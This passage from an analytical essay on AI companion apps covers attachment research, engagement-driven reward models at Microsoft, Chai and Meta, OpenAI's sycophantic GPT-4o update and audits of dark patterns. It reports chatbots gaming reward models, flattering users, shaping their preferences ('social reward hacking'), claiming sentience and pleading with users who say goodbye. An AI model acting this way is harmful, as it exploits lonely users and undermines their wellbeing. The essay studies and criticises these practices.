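| Empathetic | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Available on demand | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Sentient | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Validating | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Non-judgmental | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Elicits caregiving | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

A companion chatbot is always available, responds to the user, can follow a story and doesn't pass judgement. Other objects of attachment offer only some of these qualities. A childhood blanket is always at hand but never responds. A celebrity has an inner life but doesn't know that the fan exists. A dog responds, needs looking after and passes no judgement, but it can't follow a story about a bad day at work. A friend can follow the story, but may be asleep or may think the user was partly to blame.

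The table is more convincing as a list of features to test than as a ranking. It leaves out touch, practical help, and protection, and Bowlby saw protection as the purpose of the attachment system. A parent would score higher than an app on all three. Counting the ticks also doesn't explain the ratings of expected mourning. Replika users expected to mourn a pet more than their companion, although pets lack two of the companion's features. De Freitas describes the comparison as one of ideal types. An experimenter could switch a single companion's features on and off to find out which ones people respond to.

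His more original argument concerns caregiving. Psychologists distinguish the system that makes people seek comfort from the one that makes them offer it when others seem distressed. A celebrity never turns to an individual fan for help, but a companion can tell its user that it is lonely, and some apps produce such messages just as the user tries to leave. The user then has two reasons to stay: to keep a source of comfort and to avoid abandoning a character who appears to need them. Tamagotchi owners mostly had only the second reason. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) makes a related argument about companions' tendency to make users protective and the lack of any natural end to the relationship, although the causal links it draws are speculative.

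De Freitas uses the caregiving argument to explain why some users might see less of other people. He suggests that they may be giving the chatbot the care they would otherwise give to friends and family. Older people who have lost a spouse or a pet could be especially vulnerable, because they have fewer others to look after. Researchers usually suppose instead that the chatbot satisfies the need for company, or that users are avoiding the unpredictability of humans.

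Two predictions follow. If experimenters strengthen people's attachment to a companion, for example by personalising it, its displays of distress should then do more to keep them in the conversation. Users who feel guilty about leaving the companion, or responsible for it, should also withdraw more from other people than users who seek just as much comfort from it without feeling guilty or responsible. The second prediction is more useful because it would fail if companions merely replaced human comfort.

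### What 12 studies could establish

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion about attachment in a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that they examined 12 original studies from 2010 to 2025, separating robots from software and scripted chatbots from generative ones. They accepted that people form bonds that matter to them, but concluded that the studies do not show either attachment in the full psychological sense or a distinct behavioural addiction.

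De Freitas and the reviewers apply the same four markers, but he takes his evidence for each one largely from a different set of people. For instance, nobody showed that the teenagers who turned to companions for support would be distressed to lose them. To demonstrate attachment, researchers would need to find all four markers in the same person toward the same character.

The evidence in one of the 12 studies falls well short of that. In a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. But people can feel supported by something without being attached to it, as with a telephone helpline. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study in which the bond rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection.

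The review also has weaknesses. The records of the original database search were lost, so the reviewers went back and checked every source, dropping two and adding one they had overlooked. The resulting set is not exhaustive, and they interpreted the studies without pooling the results. They conclude that nobody has yet shown attachment in these studies, so De Freitas could still be right about some users.

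Better measurement might settle part of the dispute. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an October 2026 editorial, describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants. The scale's three components measure emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and how far people think an AI deserves respect or moral consideration. Hartanto told Research@SMU (2026) that without valid measures it is hard to know whether a study is about attachment, dependency, liking or trust. But the scale has no component for distress at separation or for use of the AI as a secure base, so a high score would not establish attachment by Ainsworth's criteria.

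The editorial proposes a more direct test of whether one particular AI has become irreplaceable. Researchers would check whether people who cannot adapt to a change in that relationship suffer longer, or have more trouble in daily life, than their general dependence on AI would predict. The editorial calls the resulting problem "AI attachment dysregulation" and presents it as a proposal, not an established syndrome.

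Researchers use the word "addiction" even more loosely. One definition in the scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes generative AI addiction as excessive attachment that is difficult to stop. Because this definition makes attachment part of addiction, researchers who use it can't ask whether one leads to the other. Impram and Szabo's team distinguished the two. By their criteria, asking a chatbot for reassurance every night is not in itself a disorder. Use becomes problematic when the person loses control of it, neglects other things for it, or continues despite real harm.

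Some people do describe harm of this kind. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on researchers who compared users' posts with six components of behavioural addiction, such as conflict and relapse. They found people who could not stop thinking about a chatbot and became anxious when they tried to quit, including one who had chest pain when not chatting. Because these people chose to write about their trouble, their posts cannot show how common it is or whether it is a separate disorder.

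### A provider who profits from need

Muldoon and Parke argue that the decisive change is in the business rather than the user's mind. They start from cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", in which people hold on to something that promises happiness but stands in its way. In what they call "cruel companionship", a lonely person turns to an app for relief, but the company can earn more if the loneliness continues. They call this conflict the "engagement–wellbeing paradox".

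Muldoon and Parke describe several ways companion apps could harm users. The app answers intimate disclosures with constant affirmation, so users may come to rely on it to manage their moods. The company can change the character or add new charges at any time, and only the user can get hurt. Time with an undemanding partner may also weaken the skills that human relationships require. Muldoon and Parke add that companies sell care from characters that cannot refuse to give it, and make these characters more appealing by drawing on old stereotypes, including the endlessly attentive woman and, in some cases, the docile Asian woman.

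People also pay for apps that help them, and Muldoon and Parke concede that the interests of company and user align to some extent. They think these interests diverge when keeping a user harms that user's wellbeing. More engagement also does not necessarily mean more profit. With a flat subscription, the company pays for the computing behind each message but earns nothing extra from it, so its most profitable customer might be somebody who keeps paying and seldom chats. Advertising and in-app purchases give it a stronger reason to prolong conversations.

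People have long made a living from others' emotional needs. The sociologist Eva Illouz, whom Muldoon and Parke discuss, traces a culture of diagnosing and selling emotional life back to the early 20th century. A therapist in private practice loses a fee when a client recovers, but therapists can see only so many people, and a busy one can fill the opening from a waiting list. An app has no such limit on users, so each one who leaves is lost revenue. Therapists may also lose their licence if they exploit a client's dependence.

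Paid carers resemble companions in another way, because part of their job is to seem warm even when they are tired. Sociologists call this emotional labour, which means managing one's feelings to produce a certain emotional state in somebody else. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?* points out that AI companions do this without tiring. A human carer's limits can be frustrating, but they may also do the client some good by giving them a reason to contact family when the carer goes home.

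Dating services are the hardest case for Muldoon and Parke's argument. A dating app can lose two customers when it makes a successful match, so its conflict of interest is similar to a companion app's. But the people users meet on a dating app act independently of the company, whereas a companion company both runs the platform and determines how the partner behaves.

Payment alone therefore can't be the decisive change. It seems more unusual that the seller controls the loved one's behaviour without a therapist's professional duties. A patient would be shocked to learn that a therapist had been recommending a brand of sleeping pill for commission. Figueroa, a legal scholar, accepts that attachment to computers is old, but sees a new phase in the commercialisation of that attachment and the growing number of providers. Figueroa is particularly concerned about companies slipping advertising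 into intimate conversations, and would prohibit them from doing so without disclosure.

If the paradox holds, users who recover from loneliness should tend to cancel, and those who spend the most should on average be doing worse than similar users who spend less. Researchers could check this if a company let them combine billing records with repeated surveys of wellbeing. They would need to know how lonely each user was at the start, since lonelier people may simply spend more.

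The charity's copy of Replika would be no better for its users on the first day, because it would include every feature the company had added to make money. But the charity could afford to remove a feature that kept people subscribed and made them unhappy. On this account, its users should gradually fare better.

### Can a machine be a friend?

Muldoon and Parke also assume that what the user receives is hollow, since an AI cannot understand or care. The philosopher John Danaher disputes this kind of assumption in a 2019 defence of friendship with robots. Danaher starts with Aristotle's highest form of friendship, in which friends wish each other well and meet as equals. Critics say that a machine cannot wish anyone well, but Danaher argues that nobody can inspect a human friend's inner life either. People judge whether their friends care by what they do over time, so a machine that consistently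 behaved the same way should pass the same test. A machine that failed could still be a friend in a lesser sense, valued for pleasure or usefulness, as a tennis partner might be.

Research on human relationships gives the more modest claim some support. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) compares chatbots with the findings of more than 50 years of psychological research on close relationships. It finds that people and chatbots can influence each other and talk often, about many things, over long periods, and that chatbots can respond in ways people experience as supportive.

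Sherry Turkle, who once studied children with Furbies, takes the opposite view. She calls what chatbots offer "pretend empathy" and argues that it weakens people's sense of what is real. *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026) reports that this warning draws on interviews with parents whose children are convinced that there is a person inside the phone. The interviews are a reason to study such children, but they don't yet prove lasting confusion, since preschoolers who thought that popcorn would spill out of an upturned television grew out of that belief.

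Adults can be persuaded as well. *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick's review of Turkle's book *Artificial Intimacy*, describes how the biologist Richard Dawkins spent hours talking to Claude and came to regard it as a conscious friend. Claude had picked up Dawkins's allusion to Thomas Nagel's essay about what it is like to be a bat, but Gleick points out that the essay was no doubt in the model's training text.

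Danaher's test faces a serious problem with language models. Years of kindness are good evidence that a human friend cares, because few people would keep it up otherwise. But a language model can produce kind words because it has learned from many examples of them. Danaher could reply that his test concerns consistent conduct, not just words, but current companions often fail that stricter version, since an update can change a character overnight.

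In later work on deception by robots, Danaher worried less about machines that display feelings they lack than about machines that conceal what they can do. On that view, a chatbot's "I missed you" may be fairly harmless in itself, but it is more troubling if the company uses the line to sell an upgrade without the user knowing.

### When the companion changes what its user wants

Kirk and colleagues argue that a relationship with an AI is significant because the user perceives it as a relationship, and that whether the AI feels anything is largely irrelevant. They focus on how anyone could tell whether such a relationship is going well, and leave aside whether it is real friendship.

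Developers usually try to align an AI system with people's goals by specifying those goals and correcting the system with feedback. This works best if the goals are stable and do not depend on the system. In a long relationship, the system may change both what users want and how they judge its replies. Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning a system while accounting for this mutual influence.

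Suppose a shy man begins using a companion app in January to practise for dates. By July he rates every conversation highly and no longer wants to meet anyone. The app now satisfies his preferences, but only because they have changed, and his ratings are no help in deciding whether the old or new ones should count. Kirk and colleagues quote a blogger with a similar experience, who had no wish to fall in love with an AI, chatted for hours without a break, and later wrote of having been "emotionally hijacked".

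Kirk and colleagues call one route to such outcomes "social reward hacking". In AI safety, reward hacking means that a system scores well in a way its makers did not intend, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. Here, an AI uses warmth, flattery or other social cues to shape what a person wants. This raises a short-term measure such as conversation length but harms the person's long-term wellbeing. They suggest that this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because there is no obvious culprit to guard against.

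One objection to discounting preferences that a companion has shaped is that every close relationship changes what people want. Someone who marries an opera lover may come to enjoy opera, and few people would say that this enjoyment doesn't count. If users' current preferences don't settle what is good for them, somebody else has to judge, and that could easily be a regulator who finds love for a machine distasteful.

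Kirk and colleagues answer by appealing to three psychological needs identified in earlier research: to feel competent, to make one's own choices and to be connected to others. In their view, a companion should help users meet these needs and should not influence them in ways they would reject if they knew about the influence and reflected on it. This limits paternalism but still allows some. The needs can conflict, as when a companion comforts a housebound woman but also leads her to phone her friends less. Kirk and colleagues present such cases as dilemmas and offer no formula for resolving them.

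Researchers could test their argument by asking people what they want from a companion and from their social lives, then giving some a companion that keeps adapting to their approval and others one that stays fixed. If the argument is right, after some months the first group's wishes should have shifted further than the second group's toward what the companion easily provides. If the shift amounts to undue influence, many people in the first group should also be unhappy about it when they see their earlier answers. The charity could cause the same shift, even without making money, if it kept training its free copy of Replika on users' ratings.

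## Company experiments that train chatbots to hold users

Microsoft, Chai Research and Meta have published papers about adjusting their chatbots to keep people talking or to bring them back. Chai and Meta judged many of these adjustments with A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives some users a new version and others the existing one, then compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change.

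A/B tests take hours or weeks, so a company cannot run one on every sentence a chatbot might write. It can instead use a reward model, a second program that scores a possible reply in a conversation. The score might estimate how likely people are to prefer that reply to another, or how likely the user is to answer it. Developers can train the chatbot to write replies that score highly, or have it write several and send only the one with the highest score.

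### XiaoIce and the length of a conversation

In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) describe how Microsoft built XiaoIce to form long-term emotional connections with users. They judged it by its number of active users and by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns a user and the chatbot exchange in a session. They treated a chat as a series of decisions aimed at maximizing CPS. At each turn, XiaoIce chose a skill, such as recommending music, and then a reply, and the user's response served as the reward.

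XiaoIce's first version averaged 5 turns per conversation in May 2014. The average rose to 7 that July, 19 in August 2015 and 23 in August 2016, and was still 23 in July 2018. Zhou and colleagues report 1 to 3 turns for digital assistants and, from their own user study, 9 for conversations between humans.

The comparison with humans is less impressive than it looks, because a human conversation can be short and still succeed, as when two flatmates agree in three turns who will buy milk. The rise over time did not come from an A/B test either. Between the second and third generations, XiaoIce gained images, voice and a Japanese version, and its active users went from 5 million to 20 million. Any of these changes could have lengthened the average conversation.

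Zhou and colleagues recognized that a short-term count is easy to inflate. A chatbot can prolong a conversation by saying that it doesn't understand, but few people will return to it. They therefore averaged CPS over millions of users and typically one to six months. They argued that even a skill that shortens conversations should help over such a long period, because people come to trust a chatbot that does useful jobs quickly.

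A long-run average of conversation length cannot distinguish comfort from dependence. One of XiaoIce's most popular skills, "Comforting Me For 33 Days", started when the software detected extremely negative feelings, which happened in more than 50 million sessions. Microsoft designed this and other "deep engagement" skills to meet users' needs and so improve long-term engagement. A grieving user who had long talks with XiaoIce every night would have raised the average whether or not she felt better at the end of the month.

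XiaoIce's designers measured success by the length of conversations, but they also thought some conversations were too long. The longest they found lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns. They limited sessions to 30 minutes, after which users had to take a short break, "for the sake of the user's health". They also worried that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality, which no human could match, might leave people addicted after very long use.

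Rinna, the Japanese version, could also generate sales by sending users a grocery coupon when something they said suggested a need. According to Zhou and colleagues, it turned many more recommendations into purchases than coupon markets or advertising campaigns did.

### Chai's bet on the next message

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often. They needed many examples of engaging and unengaging replies to train a reward model. Paying people to rate replies would have been slow and expensive, so they judged each reply by what Chai's users did next.

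In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back and as unengaging if the conversation ended there. These labels are crude, because a reply would count as unengaging even if the user stopped only because her train had arrived. Such accidents should mostly cancel out over millions of conversations, but some replies, such as "Sleep well", come before an ending for good reason. A reward model trained on these labels would probably learn to score them poorly.

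Once the reward model was trained, the chatbot wrote several possible replies, usually four, and the app sent the one the model scored highest. Suppose a user writes that work was awful today and the chatbot produces three replies. The probabilities below are invented.

| Candidate reply | User continues | User doesn't ask for a different reply | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry to hear that. Sleep well, and tomorrow will be better." | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
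| "Mine was strange too. I'm not sure I should tell you why." | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| "That sounds rough. Was it your manager again?" | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

If the reward model predicts whether the user will continue, the app sends the teasing reply about the chatbot's own strange day. Chai also had a "retry" button for getting a different reply. If the reward model predicts whether users will leave that button unpressed, the app sends the kind but final "Sleep well". If it predicts both outcomes together, the app sends the question about the manager. None of these scores reflects why the user would continue. If teasing replies keep people up to their detriment, they are a dark pattern, even though nobody at the company wrote a rule requiring them.

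Chai compared these three targets in a 30-day A/B test. It measured conversation length and 30-day retention, the share of new users active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. The changes are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
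| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10 in 100 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a relative gain of 30% adds only three more. In other tests, which used more training data, predicting continuation lengthened conversations by about 51% and predicting retries by about 21%. The biggest gain in conversation length that Irvine and colleagues report is 70%.

The target that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. The retry target, which was to avoid replies that users wanted to replace, kept about twice as many extra people on the app but barely lengthened their conversations. Perhaps people will answer a reply that irritates or teases them but are less inclined to return to the app afterward. The combined target's lead over the retry target is within the margin of error, so the test doesn't show that predicting continuation added anything to retention.

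Chai also trained a reward model on users' explicit ratings to predict which replies would get four stars, the highest rating, but it had no clear effect on conversation length. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so a top rating carried little information. The result also illustrates why companies that want longer conversations prefer to train on users' behaviour rather than their opinions. The paper is unfinished in places, with "X%" in place of one result, but each group in the retention tests had at least 10,000 new users.

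In a later experiment, Chai had three fairly small language models take turns at random in the same conversation. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, report that each model alone produced less engagement than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, but the mixture produced more and retained users better. They conclude that people found the mixture more "engaging, entertaining and useful". Retention and time spent can support "engaging", but nobody asked the users whether the chats were useful. The experiment also complicates the idea that users become attached to one irreplaceable figure, since the model behind a character could change from one message to the next.

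### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta lets people create and share AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company developed 15 successive versions of the language model behind these characters, starting from its own Llama 3.1. The public launch was in July 2024, and eight more versions followed by the spring of 2025. The stated goal was to broaden and deepen users' engagement.

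The name refers to a cycle in which each version produces conversations that help train the next. Meta first filters these conversations for safety and for information that could identify people. It then removes near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample, so that a few popular characters don't dominate.

If the conversation remains in the sample, trained annotators may see it with two possible replies from the pirate and choose the more engaging one. They also mark replies that refuse a harmless request or repeat a stock phrase, and rewrite some of the bad ones. A preference model, the main reward model in the system, learns from their choices. It gives each reply a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely an annotator is to prefer one reply to the other:

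P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one scores a point higher than the other, its chance is about 73%. During training, the developers adjust the model until its scores fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

Other reward models, which Nie and colleagues call user signal models, learn from the public's behavior. One predicts whether the user will continue the conversation within 10 minutes of a reply, and others predict emoji reactions such as a thumbs-up.

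Meta then fine-tunes the chatbot, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Meta first trains it to imitate high-scoring replies. Later the chatbot generates its own replies, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Versions that pass internal checks go into a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. Meta releases the winning version to the public and repeats the cycle.

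#### Breadth, depth and the results

Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which users in a group were active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at least once. For example, in a seven-day test with four users, one chats every day and sends 140 messages, another chats on two days and sends 10, and two never open the app. Breadth is the average of 7/7, 2/7, 0 and 0, or about 32%. Depth is 150 messages divided by two active users, or 75.

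In this example, one person accounts for nearly all the depth. If a new version drove away the occasional user, depth would jump from 75 to 140 even though nobody had sent more messages. The drop in breadth would reveal the loss, which is a good reason to read the two measures together.

| Version | Released | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% |
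| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues summarise these results as an improvement in seven of the eight versions. Each measure did improve in seven versions, but only six versions improved on both, and in four of those both gains were statistically significant. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth for version 14 and 19.4% in depth for version 13. These are large effects for a change that users might have noticed only as a slightly livelier character.

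Some of the gains had little to do with wording. In version 10, characters began sending pictures without being asked, which helped raise breadth. Depth was also 10.6% higher when Meta trained the same model on conversations with its latest version instead of older ones.

The method failed with version 12. One reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on public conversations, an unusually high rate, but users became less engaged. The chatbot had learned to write replies that the reward model rated highly and people didn't like. Nie and colleagues then set a rule, which seems to rest mainly on this one failure, that the win rate should stay below 65%. They write that later versions kept to it, but version 14 reached 68.1% on one of the two measures for public conversations and had the largest gain in breadth of any version.

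#### A small role for "user continues"

Chai built its reward model around whether the user would continue the conversation. Meta relied on that signal much less. Its developers used it, along with the thumbs-up signal, to help rank candidate replies when collecting examples for the chatbot to imitate. They did not use it in the later stage of training, where the chatbot learns from scores on its own replies.

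Nie and colleagues thought that a chatbot could exploit such signals too easily. For example, people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a reward model trained on thumbs-ups learns to reward flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict the reaction from the type of conversation without judging the reply.

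These objections concern the signal's accuracy. Meta still wanted users to continue, and the annotators whose judgement it trusted more were choosing the more engaging reply. In a small study, the continuation and thumbs-up models largely matched the preference model on which versions were better. Human ratings therefore made the training harder to game without changing its aim.

### Does engagement show quality?

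The companies have a reasonable case for measuring engagement. Nobody has to talk to a pirate chatbot on Instagram, so people who return to one probably get something out of it. An entertaining conversation also can't be checked against a correct answer the way a maths problem can. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) treats XiaoIce's long sessions as proof of its value in people's daily lives, and Lu and colleagues call users' behaviour a meaningful measure of quality.

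Some of the published results support them. Chai kept more users by avoiding replies that they disliked. Meta's characters also became better at staying in character. The share of replies that broke the creator's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 of the model to 5.8% in version 8. The characters preached less, too. Most users would probably welcome these changes even if the changes didn't lead them to send more messages.

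But people may use a chatbot heavily because they struggle to stop, not because they are satisfied. Suppose two people each send a character 150 messages in a week. One is recovering from an operation and enjoys the company, while the other means to stop at midnight and is still typing at three. Engagement depth is the same for both. An A/B test can show that a new version caused people to send more messages, but not whether the extra messages were good for them.

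None of the companies' papers reports wellbeing as an outcome of these tests. Nie and colleagues write that Meta's characters serve entertainment, social connection and wellbeing. They track more than 30 measures, including emoji use and scores on maths and coding tests, but not whether users felt less lonely. Meta could have measured this by surveying a random sample of each test group before and after the week-long test. A week might be too short, though, since randomised trials have found that early preferences overstate a chatbot's lasting appeal.

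Long conversations can also be a warning sign. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to send or receive such messages. MIT Media Lab also found that extended daily use of ChatGPT was associated with worse outcomes, but did not establish which caused which.

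A reward model can predict whether a user will keep chatting without identifying the reason. If claims of sentience tend to come before long conversations in its training data, the model may score those claims highly, and the chatbot will then make more of them. Neither Chai nor Meta reports testing for this, though it would be fairly easy to count declarations of love and claims of sentience in replies before and after training.

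### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim for

Two large developers of general-purpose assistants have publicly rejected engagement for its own sake. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants its assistant to have. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because they benefit, not because they feel compelled. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic uses the constitution in training but acknowledges that Claude's replies may not always live up to it.

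OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success. It also introduced break reminders for long sessions and acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Yet OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is close to what Chai measured as retention. OpenAI takes these returns as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but daily use alone doesn't show whether someone is getting useful help with a job search or has stopped calling friends.

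Return rates had already influenced OpenAI's decisions a few months earlier. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders began receiving puzzling emails that March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of ChatGPT's success. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought a new version was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the newspaper as reporting that the team lost the argument after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

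OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses it as an example of sycophancy, in which a model seeks people's approval by flattering or agreeing with them instead of helping them. OpenAI withdrew the update and later said that it had changed how it used feedback. The A/B tests had correctly measured whether people came back, but the staff who objected had noticed a problem that return rates did not measure.

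OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) goes further than the 2025 statement. The Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, commits OpenAI to optimising replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI describes the document as partly a target. The word "non-beneficial" also lets the company decide which time spent with ChatGPT benefits users, and return rates do not measure that benefit.

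## Outside audits of companion apps

People outside a company rarely see its A/B tests or reward models, but anyone can open an account, use the app and record what happens. Such audits can show what a product does to its users, but they are much weaker evidence of why it does so. A manipulative sentence may come from a manager's decision, engagement training, a character another user wrote, or the fiction and forum posts in a language model's training data.

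### Five apps from sign-up to cancellation

Rauh and colleagues listed more than 130 apps and chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise the character. In November 2025 they tested Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in three rounds. In the first, a researcher signed up and created a character. In the second, the researcher explored the whole app without a subscription, sending a few messages, trying the memory, voice and image features, and opening every settings page, shop and minigame. In the third, the researcher bought a little in-app currency and then a subscription, tried what it unlocked, and followed the steps to cancel. The researcher also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived.

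One person followed the same script on every app and recorded the screen. The whole team annotated the first round to get used to the questions, such as whether a screen left out necessary information or greyed out the "disagree" button. For the later rounds, two researchers annotated each app independently, then met to merge their notes. To miss as little as possible, they included patterns that only one of them had noticed at first. After discussion, they still disagreed about 23 of the 276 dark patterns.

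| App | Dark patterns | Anthropomorphism | Stereotyping or erotic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 63 | 51 | 2 |
| Linky | 59 | 18 | 33 |
| HiWaifu | 53 | 19 | 3 |
| Paradot | 51 | 58 | 13 |
| Nomi | 50 | 25 | 4 |
| Total | 276 | 171 | 55 |

The apps differ much less in dark patterns than in the other two columns. Nomi has no levels, games or shop, yet its dark pattern count is close to HiWaifu's. Linky accounts for most of the stereotyping and erotic content, including characters whose descriptions suggest incest. The researcher had registered as a man looking for women, so the app might have shown other users different content, although some of this material appeared before it asked for those details. Annotators also have more chances to find something in an app with more screens, so small differences in these counts mean little.

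Many of the 276 dark patterns are familiar from free phone games. In 53 cases, the app presented choices unequally, for example with a large "subscribe" button and a small X for declining. All five apps use in-app currency, which makes it harder to see how much real money one has spent. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users some of this currency for opening the app each day, and Linky puts this reward on the subscription page. Linky and Paradot also give users currency for turning on notifications. Rauh and colleagues did not run their script on ordinary games or on a non-commercial companion, so the totals can't show whether companion apps are worse than other apps that depend on in-app purchases.

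Other patterns use the relationship itself. Linky, Paradot and Replika give the relationship a level, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy" with the character. Paradot announced that it was creating memories, then showed an upgrade offer when the researcher tapped to read them. Replika displays the user's companion in the background of its subscription pages, and the companion responds happily when the user buys things for it.

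Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. Some came from characters and some apparently from other people on the app, and the researchers could not always tell which. To stop the notifications, a user has to find at least four settings on two screens.

The researcher also told each character that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged the user not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Replika's asked why the user wanted to cancel their chats. HiWaifu's was mildly reproachful but walked away, and Paradot sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression. These results are little more than anecdotal because the researcher sent only one such message per app.

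Rauh and colleagues count something as a dark pattern whether or not the designer meant to manipulate anyone. Their team's policy brief, *AI Companions* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026), goes further and treats including known manipulative elements as sufficient evidence of intent. That inference is reasonable for a subscription page, which somebody had to design, but less convincing for what the characters write. Of the 171 instances of anthropomorphism, 67 were in the interface and 84 were in text or images generated by a model. The researchers could not separate the two in the other 20.

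The team also searched nearly 14,000 Google Play reviews for the same behaviours. Users complained most clearly about crashes and poor performance, including characters that forgot what they were told. Some of the apps had made misleading claims, such as offering "infinite" memory. Anthropomorphism came up more often in positive reviews than in negative ones, so users may be paying for a feature that worries researchers.

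### Replies to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested on a much larger scale how apps respond to a goodbye. They first looked at real conversations on three companion apps and found that nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before they left, more often after a long conversation. A goodbye gives the app advance notice that it is about to lose the user's attention, which it doesn't get when someone simply closes the window.

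In the paper's main audit, GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers did this 200 times on each of six apps. The abstract describes the audit as covering "1,200 real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real. Two of the researchers sorted these replies by tactic.

In the October 2025 version of the paper, 37.4% of replies from five of the apps were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, gave no manipulative replies, and including it would lower the average to about 31%. Some accounts, such as Haebom's summary on *Daily Arxiv*, give 43% for six apps, a figure that seems to come from an earlier version.

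The two coders agreed almost perfectly, so they evidently applied their categories consistently. Their agreement doesn't show whether other people would call these replies manipulative. The most common tactic, "premature exit", includes lines such as "You're leaving already?", which many polite hosts also say to their guests. When the researchers later showed ordinary Americans an example of each of five tactics, the participants rated every one as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

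Chai trained its chatbot to write replies that users would answer, yet it had the lowest rate of clingy goodbyes among the five commercial companion apps. This counts against the idea that engagement training leads directly to such goodbyes. But Chai also trained against replies that users wanted to replace, which may have discouraged pleading, and its models may have changed since it published those experiments in 2023. Flourish, a wellness app, shows that a companion doesn't have to plead with its users, but a single app isn't enough to establish that a company's motives make the difference.

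#### Whether the tactics work

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies keep people talking by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion that ran on GPT-4. The participants then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

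| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds spent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
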